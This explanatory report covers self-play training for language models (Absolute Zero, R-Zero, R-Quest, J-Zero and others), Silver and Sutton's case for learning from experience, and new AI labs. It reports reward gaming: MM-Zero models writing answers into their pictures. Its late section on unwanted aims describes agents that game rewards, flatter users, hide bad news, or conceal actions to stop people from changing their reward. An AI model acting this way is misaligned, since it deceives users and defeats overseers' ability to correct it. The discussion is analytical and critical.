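But mathematics has no opponent to supply new challenges, so a model needs another source of problems. AlphaProof's developers had a language model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because a mistranslated statement usually still gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest it also set its own tasks, generating variations of each problem and training on them until it found a full proof.

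### Verifiable rewards still need problems

Developers of language models use the same principle in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answers with known ones. People don't have to write out the reasoning, but they do have to supply problems with reliable answers. Published training sets for models with 7 billion parameters range from about 2,000 to 484,000 problems.

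For longer tasks, developers build environments that combine a task, tools and a scoring program. One might contain a copy of a software project with a bug, plus tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. Building these environments takes skilled work, which is one reason developers pay experts to write problems. Self-play could let the model do some of that work.

### How Absolute Zero works

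Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write programming tasks and solve them. Each round has five steps:

1. The model receives a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards programs that crash, use risky functions or give different results on two runs, and records the output of the rest.
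3. The system hides one part of the task, and the model makes several attempts to work it out.
4. The interpreter checks the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model both as proposer and as solver.

Suppose the model writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list. For the list 3, 4, 7, 10, it returns 14. This invented example can become three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to find |
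|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the list 3, 4, 7, 10 | The output, 14 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 14 | Any list that gives 14, such as 6, 8 |
| Induction | Several lists with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden lists |

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

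proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.25 if the model solves a task in six of eight attempts, and 0.75 if it succeeds in only two. Tasks that the model always or never solves receive no reward, because it has little to learn from them. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say it rewards moderate difficulty the most.

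The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on problems that people had collected. All are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before self-play | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
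| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2% | 45.8% | 41.5% |

Absolute Zero had the highest average score, 1.8 points ahead of the next-best model. Its lead in coding was only 0.3 points, and models trained on mathematics problems were better at mathematics.

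The most surprising result is that training only on code raised mathematics scores by 15 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human coding problems. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those models started from a version of Qwen2.5 that already scored 37% in mathematics and had less room to improve. But the two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained only about 4 points.

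### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means only that nobody supplied questions and answers for this last stage of training. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, Absolute Zero started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Before any self-play, the 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 56.6% on the coding tests. People also designed the Python language, the three types of task and the instructions for proposing them.

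The starting model strongly affects how much self-play helps. A coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, one with 7 billion gained 10.2, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from a set of human mathematics problems. This kind of self-play can reduce the need for human problems, but it doesn't replace the text used in pretraining.

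### Why self-play stalls

An interpreter can't check the answers to most ordinary questions, so R-Zero, another 2025 method, uses majority voting. It starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of answers that match it, the questioner's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is highest when half the answers match. The questioner loses reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

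In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

One cause was invalid questions. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check samples of 200 questions and found that the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero made this worse by keeping only questions on which the solver's repeated answers partly agreed. Of the questions that passed this filter in the fifth round, 28% were valid. A question with a missing condition can easily produce conflicting answers, which R-Zero treats as a sign of useful difficulty.

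To test whether invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired set scored 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the copy trained on the set with invalid questions.

The model's own answers also became unreliable. By the tenth round, the most common answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions. The solver was mostly learning to repeat its own mistakes, which majority voting could not detect.

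Questions can also test the same skill in different words. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits, for example, may need the same equations as one about vehicles and their wheels. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for repetition fell over time while actual repetition rose. The penalty compared only the wording of questions within a batch, so the questioner could reuse ideas from earlier batches or reword the same idea. In the R-Zero run with Qwen3-4B, the five most common types of question grew from 17% of the solver's training questions in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

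Access to outside facts doesn't necessarily prevent an early peak. Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer used the same search engine to write questions that often needed several steps, and it earned most when exactly one of the solver's five attempts succeeded. Performance peaked within about 50 training steps in the first round. Later rounds added little:

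| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.4% | 31.9% | 32.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 36.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |

Further rounds brought little or no improvement. Still, the smaller model had matched a search system trained on human questions, which scored 32.7%, and the larger one had come within about a point of the corresponding system. Yue and colleagues attribute some of the instability to a fault in how the system handled tokens across several searches, so a lack of useful questions may not fully explain the plateau.

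### Runs that kept improving

Several teams have made self-play last longer by controlling which questions the model trains on. R-Diverse uses a separate coding model to turn each question into a short program, then compares the programs instead of the wording. It also stores questions from earlier rounds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 52.6% over five rounds.

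*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) instead divides mathematics into 128 regions, based on about 12,500 existing problems. The questioner earns a bonus for questions from neglected regions, but only if the solver succeeds between 50% and 90% of the time. This method, Prism, beat R-Zero by about 4 points on each of two mathematics tests.

The method in *Questioning the Questions*, R-Quest, deals with both bad and repeated questions. Before self-play begins, the solver learns to reject invalid questions. During self-play, it makes nine attempts at each new question, and the system discards the question if most attempts call it invalid. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each remaining question with eight others from the same batch, and the questioner earns no reward if any of them is the same type. If a fraction p of the batch is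 of that type, the chance of passing is about

(1 − p)^8

A type that makes up 10% of the batch passes 43% of the time, while one that makes up 30% passes 6% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered the solver's scores, possibly because it blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5% of its questions were valid. Removing the validity check made the score collapse in late rounds, while removing the repetition check caused a milder decline. But the solver had learned to spot invalid questions from labels made by GPT-5.6-Sol, and its training reused some of those examples in every round. R-Quest therefore relies partly on distillation, although the initial training on those labels alone raised the score by less than a percentage point.

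Self-play can also work with images. In *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model describes a picture and writes questions about it, a second writes code to draw it, and a third answers the questions. The 8-billion-parameter model improved in each of five rounds, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the first. At the start, the smaller model's code produced a picture about 40% of the time, compared with 70% for the larger one.

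MM-Zero also shows how easily a flawed reward can lead a model to produce poor tasks. When the researchers removed a limit on the reward for solvable questions, the model increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures. When they removed the reward for variety, it drew mostly simple types of picture, such as histograms, and its score fell from 51.7% to 49.4% between the first and third rounds.

| Method and starting model | Before self-play | Best score | Last score |
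|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 46.2% | 49.1% (round 3) | 34.6% (round 10) |
| R-Quest, Qwen3-4B | 46.2% | 51.9% (round 10) | 51.9% (round 10) |
| R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 52.6% (round 5) | 52.6% (round 5) |
| MM-Zero, Qwen3-VL-4B | 50.2% | 53.5% (round 1) | 53.4% (round 3) |
| MM-Zero, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.7% | 54.5% (round 5) | 54.5% (round 5) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the teams tested their models differently. When the R-Quest team ran R-Diverse themselves, for example, the same starting model improved by 3.7 points rather than 10.

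A small amount of human data can also help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Its method, R-Few, takes a small sample of these, gives the questioner up to five examples from it at a time, and also trains the solver on it. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

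| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with about 2,300 examples | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with about 11,600 examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| SPICE, with documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Full set of 232,000 examples | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did slightly better with 5% of the examples plus self-play than with the full set. The smaller model still did better with more human data. SPICE uses human text but no human-written questions. Its questioner writes questions about documents from a large collection, and the correct answers come from those documents. This avoids the problem of a majority vote picking a wrong answer, but the method depends on a supply of good documents.

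### Does each round add something to learn?

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for these plateaus. When one model proposes tasks, solves them and checks the answers, everything it produces comes from the same parameters. It can keep generating new examples after they have stopped teaching it anything. The researchers argue that self-play can keep improving the model only if each round contains more learnable information than the last. Learnable information here means patterns that the model can discover with its limited computing power.

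They propose three ways to achieve this. The first is to use tasks that are easier to set and check than to solve, and to build the next proposer and verifier from each improved solver. The second is to give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks get richer. The third is to have the system search for outside information suited to its current weaknesses, because a model that learns only from its own output will eventually run out of useful material.

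To test the idea, Liu and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero set-up on a small scale and used epiplexity to estimate how much learnable information the tasks contained. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained more than the other two kinds. The amount fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising. Increasing the solver's size raised the amount it could extract up to a point, then lowered it, perhaps because larger solvers began to memorise.

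These results fit the theory but don't establish that a lack of learnable information causes the plateaus. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is new and that what it counts may not be useful for the task. The title's "only" also looks too strong, because R-Quest improved without a larger model or a search for new information, apart from the labels it reused.

However, R-Quest's later gains were small. Its score passed 49.1% after one round and reached 51.6% within five, but the next five rounds added only 0.3 points. Better questions prevented a collapse, but the model was learning very little by the end. AlphaZero could keep improving for longer because the rules of chess allow far more positions than it could explore, and every game gave it a reliable result.

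### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A higher score may mean that a model has learned something new, or that it now more reliably finds answers it could already reach. Researchers try to separate these by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

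*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), from a Tsinghua University group that includes members of the Absolute Zero team, reports this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of. Distillation from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

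Other work raises doubts about results from Qwen models in particular. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a Qwen2.5 mathematics model improved by about 21 points on a standard test with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Since random rewards can't teach mathematics, the training must have brought out something the Qwen model had already learned. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that some gains from reinforcement learning may rest on memorised pretraining data. Most of the self-play experiments use Qwen models, and Absolute Zero's much smaller gain with Llama fits this concern.

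Longer and more varied training has given more encouraging results. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The model learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. It improved most where the original model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve did not grow.

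Experiments with artificial tasks make it easier to know what a model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a model first learned a set of invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then taught it to combine more than two, while imitating correct solutions to the same problems did not. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used small models trained only on data the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning extended what these models could do, but only when they had learned the basic skills in pretraining and the new problems were just beyond what they could already solve.

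Reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least by combining skills in new ways, but ordinary training runs often don't. AlphaZero is an extreme case because it had no skill before it began to play. For language models, the experiments support the idea behind the proposer's reward, that training should aim for problems at the edge of the model's ability, but they don't show that current self-play methods have taken models beyond that edge. The studies of Absolute Zero, R-Diverse and R-Quest mainly report success on a single attempt, so their gains could come from more reliable use of abilities the models already had.

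### Tasks without a verifier

Much useful work, such as giving advice or writing a letter, has no single correct answer. A common substitute for a verifier is another model that scores the answers, but the solver may learn to exploit that model's biases, such as scoring long answers higher.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid a judge by using hints. A proposer writes a request together with a hint, and another model, the generator, answers the request with and without it. The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original answer:

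hint effect = average of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)]

The average covers the tokens of the answer written without the hint. A large value means the hint made the original answer look unlikely, which suggests the hint contained something the generator had missed. Training then makes the generator favour answers like the ones it gave with hints. The researchers keep only the half of the examples in which the hint had the smaller effect, partly because a hint with a very large effect may give away the answer.

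After two rounds, Qwen3-8B's average on tests of conversation, following instructions and mathematics rose from 34.0% to 35.4%, and Llama 3.1's from 42.8% to 43.9%. Qwen's conversation score fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, while Llama's rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. R-Zero lowered the average for both models. G-Zero's weakness is that a hint can change an answer without improving it. The researchers' mathematical guarantee assumes that answers with hints are usually better, but the training process doesn't check this.

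*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) keeps a judge but trains it alongside the other models, because a fixed judge can only teach the solver distinctions that the judge already recognises. Training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so the researchers use pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, they prefer the solver's answer to one from the model that set the task, since only the solver has practised answering. In others, one answer is written in a single attempt and the other is built by splitting the task into parts and combining the results, and they prefer the second.

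J-Zero beat competing methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the competing methods, including G-Zero, got worse after two. Comparisons with a fixed judge suggest that training the judge was the main reason.

However, the judge started as an existing model with 8 billion parameters that other developers had already trained to rate answers. Its later training also depends on the answer expected to be better in each pair actually being better. Splitting a task into parts may usually give a more complete answer, but it could also give a longer and less coherent one, which would teach the judge to prefer the wrong qualities. Human ratings of answers from the later rounds would show whether the judge had become better at rating answers or had only changed which ones it preferred.

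## Why do some researchers expect AI to learn mainly from its own experience?

Self-play tends to stall when one model sets the tasks, solves them and judges the answers, because no new information comes in. An agent, a system that acts and observes the results, can get new information from the world. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that data from agents' own experience will become the main source of improvement in AI and will eventually dwarf human data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

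Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers have already used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. A model that only imitates people can become competent at many things, but in important fields it probably can't go beyond what people know.
3. A model soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data.
4. Data from interaction keeps getting better as the agent does.

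In Silver and Sutton's account, reinforcement learning systems had mastered games such as backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft before language models arrived. A simulator gave these systems endless practice, and the rules defined winning, but they never succeeded at open-ended problems in the real world. Models trained on human text had a far wider range of abilities, but they lacked the earlier systems' capacity to discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero had done with new chess strategies. Silver and Sutton expect learning from experience to combine that wide range with the capacity for discovery.

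### How well the premises hold

Human data is running short in some subjects but not others. Microsoft, for example, was short of mathematics data for MAI-Thinking-1 but had more ordinary web text than it used. Silver and Sutton limit their claim of a shortage to data that can improve a strong model in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, which is close to what Microsoft found. They also write that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement.

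These researchers use a thought experiment to illustrate the limits of imitation. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago by divine will, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved past each of these explanations by testing predictions against the world, which a pure imitator never does. The experiment with invented operations on strings gives some support to this argument, since a model learned to build longer combinations of the operations through reinforcement learning but not by imitating correct solutions.

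But even if imitation has limits, human data can still lead to new discoveries. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. The scientific literature may well contain the evidence for other discoveries that nobody has made yet, and a model that can reason about what it has read could make some of them without a new experiment.

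The premise about synthetic data is nearly true by definition, because it covers only fixed methods. Gains from distillation do level off as a model approaches its teacher, but developers change their methods. SynPro, for example, updates its generator whenever the model trained on its output stops improving. The argument depends on the stronger claim that people can't keep improving these methods fast enough, which Silver and Sutton don't defend in the essay.

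Interaction provides better data as an agent improves, but only while there is more to learn from the environment. An agent that plays noughts and crosses soon plays perfectly, and more games are useless after that. The real world won't run out of things to learn, but the part an agent can reach might. The models in Dr. Zero could search all of Wikipedia but still made most of their progress in the first round.

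### What would change in an agent

Silver and Sutton describe four ways in which such agents would differ from the language models of early 2025.

| Feature | Language models trained on human data | Agents that learn from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Short conversations, with little carried over | One continuous stream lasting months or years |
| Actions and observations | Text to and from a user | Software, sensors, laboratory equipment and people |
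| Reward | An expert's opinion of an answer | Measured consequences of an action |
| Planning | Reasoning that imitates human thought | Predictions of what each action will do |

One of their examples is a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. It tracks the user's sleep, activity and diet for many months, so it can give advice that has no immediate benefit but helps later. Its reward comes from signals such as resting heart rate. Before it recommends a gym or a health podcast, it predicts how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then corrects its predictions when the real readings arrive. A system that makes such predictions is called a world model.

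The change in reward matters most to their case against human data. When an expert rates a cake recipe without baking it, the agent can only learn what experts think makes a good recipe, and can't discover a better one that they would dismiss. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures a consequence of using the recipe. Human opinions can still supply the reward, as long as people give them after trying the result.

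Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking. They expect agents to find more efficient ways to think, and acknowledge that this could make future systems harder for people to interpret.

### Why Sutton rejects synthetic data

Sutton has since taken a harder line, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview. His reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Part of the argument is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't contain complete models of each other. A simulator is smaller still, so it will leave out most of the friction and wear in a robot's motors, and it can't reveal what a particular person is thinking.

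Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now business partner, adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is worth making. Suppose a developer wants a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate useful examples. A drone that learned from its own flights could learn without their help.

The interviewers objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and that this works well. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, find out where it differed from real roads, and correct it, probably several times. He accepts that agents should practise in simulation, but he wants the agent itself to learn the simulator from experience and fix it whenever a prediction fails, so that people don't have to maintain it.

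This argument works better as a claim about observations than about synthetic data in general. It is consistent with the data processing inequality, since rewriting text can't give a model information about a motor that nobody has measured. But much synthetic data is meant only to help models learn more from facts that people have already written down. A good deal of experimental evidence shows that rephrasing pages does this, which counts against calling the practice a mistake. Learning from experience still depends partly on people, who have to choose the drone's sensors, controls and reward.

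### Learning that never stops

If no model can capture the whole world, every model will be used in situations its training didn't prepare it for. Sutton concludes that agents have to keep learning while people use them. Language models can use what a user tells them in a conversation, but their parameters normally stay fixed after release. An employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and Sutton argues that nobody could put all of that into a model in advance.

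A model could keep training on each new example, but this can destroy what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its autocomplete model in large batches. Javed points out that this approach doesn't help someone who wants to teach a personal copy of a model something specific.

Sutton believes that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with two changes:

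- Each parameter gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it. The system learns these sizes as it goes. Most become tiny, so a new example changes only the parts of the network that need to change.
- The network keeps adding new units with random starting values, and ordinary training then finds out which are useful. Standard training uses random values only at the start, and Sutton argues that the variety they provide eventually runs out. The version with new units is called continual backpropagation, and he and his colleagues published it in *Nature*.

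Javed says that developers can't simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the model has to learn its step sizes from the start of training. A convincing test would therefore require training a large new model.

It is also unclear how much an agent needs to change its parameters. A model can keep notes and read them later, which may be enough to remember a client's preferences. Javed's counterexample is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet, and no written note could replace that practice. Office work may depend less on this kind of practice than walking does, but the interview includes no measurements that would settle the question.

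Several AI systems have learned a model of their world and then planned with it, although Sutton says there are no real examples, except perhaps an odd one. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped to build, learned to predict the course of games without being given their rules, and V-JEPA 2 planned a robot arm's movements with a model learned from video. Javed's narrower version of Sutton's claim is easier to defend, because these systems mostly predict the next move or moment, while a person planning a trip thinks in larger steps, such as taking a flight, and forms those concepts without help from an engineer.

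### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

Silver and Sutton give new theorems as one example of knowledge that existing human data can't contain, and AI systems have now produced some. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, volunteer mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines.

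These results support the claim that AI can go beyond human knowledge when it learns from more than imitation. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, but the results don't show how much it contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test each model on the same problems before and after that training, and Alpöge's own part in the work complicates the comparison.

The results also count against the idea that language models are the wrong foundation, because both models started with pretraining on human text. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an April 2026 interview, Silver says he expects the attempt to build superintelligence from language models to fail. Sutton said in 2025 that language models start "in the wrong place". Their joint essay fits the evidence better than either statement, because it suggests that the move to experience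 may already have begun with language models.

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview that predates these proofs, Sutton says that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. In mathematics the rules are known and a proof checker such as Lean determines exactly what each step leads to, whereas an agent in a hospital or a factory has to discover the consequences of its actions. The distinction is sound, so the 2026 proofs are weak evidence about such agents, whether they start from human text or from nothing.

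### Is human text a necessary starting point?

Patel's main objection is that reinforcement learning needs some early success to build on. A model pretrained on human text gets some answers right, so training has something to reward. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and an agent earns a reward only at the end. If it gets each step right with probability q, its chance of success is

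q^20

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, an agent that picks at random among ten actions at each step has a 1 in 10^20 chance of completing it. At a million attempts a second, its first success would take about 3 million years on average. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts.

Sutton's answer to the problem of distant rewards is temporal-difference learning, a method he developed. The agent learns a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out from the current situation. Each step then produces its own learning signal:

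signal = reward received + new estimate − old estimate

If capturing a piece raises a chess player's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the move receives a signal of 0.2 immediately, without waiting for the game to end. The same principle could reward progress towards a goal that takes ten years, such as building a company. This method makes learning from rare rewards much more efficient, but the agent still has to learn the estimates from the results of actual attempts. Even beginners at chess finish games and sometimes win, but an agent that types random characters may never produce a working program to learn from.

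Sutton has two other replies. One is that a pretrained model doesn't have prior knowledge in a useful sense, because predicting what people would write gives it no goal, and so no standard of right and wrong. This objection is much weaker once reinforcement learning gives the model a goal. Results can then show whether the model's guesses are right, and Sutton says prior knowledge should be testable in this way.

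The other reply comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that, over the history of AI, general methods that make better use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful but always has been in practice, because researchers become attached to it, though he admits this explanation is speculative. AlphaZero is a good example of the pattern, since it did better than AlphaGo without learning from any human games. But it had a perfect simulator and a clear winner in each game, and most work doesn't have a perfect simulator or such a clear measure of success.

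The two men also disagreed about how people learn. Patel described Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but considered imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. Even if he is right about people, an agent meant to do human work may need imitation more than trial and error.

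By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and he expects people to copy an experienced robot rather than train each new one from scratch.

### Two companies that are testing these ideas

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the round the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Of the six new cofounders, four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II. The company has also arranged to use Google Cloud's Vera Rubin processors, according to Adshead (2026),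 in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

Ineffable Intelligence's plan is the purest version of the argument. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own actions, without pretraining or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". That sounds like a simulated world, and if so, Silver is relying on the kind of world that Sutton considers far too small. Silver may be right that a rich enough simulation teaches general skills, but the agent would still have to learn about real people and machines later.

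Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed in the summer of 2026. He had been working at Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with today's hardware, since storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will be about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would need about 20 by then.

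Cole (2026), in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, reports that Oak Lab announced its first investors in November but not how much they invested. Sequoia has invested in both Oak Lab and Ineffable, so its interview and its description of Ineffable are partly promotion. Neither company appears to have published any results yet. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first. That is plausible for a new approach, but it also means poor early results wouldn't count against it.

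A third company, Induction Labs, does report a result. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a model trained on experience it found for itself beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal tasks. This is one benchmark, and terminals give unusually quick and clear feedback. The result is some evidence that a model can choose useful things to explore, but it doesn't show that a model could do so in a workplace.

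### Where the rewards would come from

Most work has no score. A manager who handles a difficult conversation, for example, gets no number at the end. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, including costs, exam results, energy use, sales and crop yields. They don't propose to give each agent one of these for life. Instead, a neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simplified version might be

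reward = a × improvement in resting heart rate + b × hours of sleep + c × steps walked

The system then learns on two levels. The agent looks for actions that increase the reward, while the user's feedback adjusts a, b and c. If the user reports feeling exhausted, the system can give more weight to sleep and less to walking. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

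Learning from these signals works best when they are closely tied to what the user wants. Exam results are a reasonable measure of someone's Spanish but a poor measure of whether a teacher has made a student curious. For a letter of condolence, it is hard to think of any signal except the reader's opinion. Many signals also have several causes. Sales may rise because of an agent's advice or because a competitor closed, and the agent may need many examples to tell the difference.

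### Could the rewards teach unwanted aims?

An agent may also learn to raise the measurement without doing what the user wanted. For example, a fitness tracker will record many steps if it is strapped to a dog. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2025 that rewards taken from the environment could give agents aims that their developers never intended. The risk grows as agents become more capable, because they can find more ways to increase their reward.

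Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such errors. In the standard example of an AI that maximises paperclip production, they suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

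Their answer is reasonable for mistakes that users notice early and can undo, such as too much walking. It is weaker when the agent starts optimizing for the feedback itself. An agent that learns over months what makes its user report satisfaction may find that flattery works as well as good advice, or that hiding bad news works better, and a user who is pleased with the result has no reason to correct it.

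Planning makes the problem harder. An agent with a good world model could predict that people will change its reward if they become concerned. If it chooses actions by how well they score under its current reward, it has a reason to hide anything that would concern people. Silver and Sutton don't explain how to prevent this, although they acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

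They do see one source of safety in the physical world, where having to wait for real results may slow AI's improvement of itself. A new drug, for example, still needs years of trials, however clever its designer. This protection is much weaker in software and mathematics, where an agent can test an idea in seconds.

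## How much data could interaction and experiment supply?

People exchange billions of messages a day with chatbots, and companies pay workers to wear cameras so that robots can learn from the recordings. Automated laboratories can test thousands of mixtures a month, and telescopes and DNA sequencers record more data than anyone can look through. The table compares examples of these sources by volume, cost and delay.

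| Source | Volume | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | About 4 to 5 billion ChatGPT messages a day | Little beyond running the product | Seconds to hours for a user's reaction |
| Body-worn cameras | At least 7.3 million hours a year for one customer | About 600 to 800 yuan ($85 to $115) an hour | The length of the task, plus processing |
| Robots | About one hour for each new task, after 500,000 hours of general recordings | Robots, operators and repairs | The length of the task |
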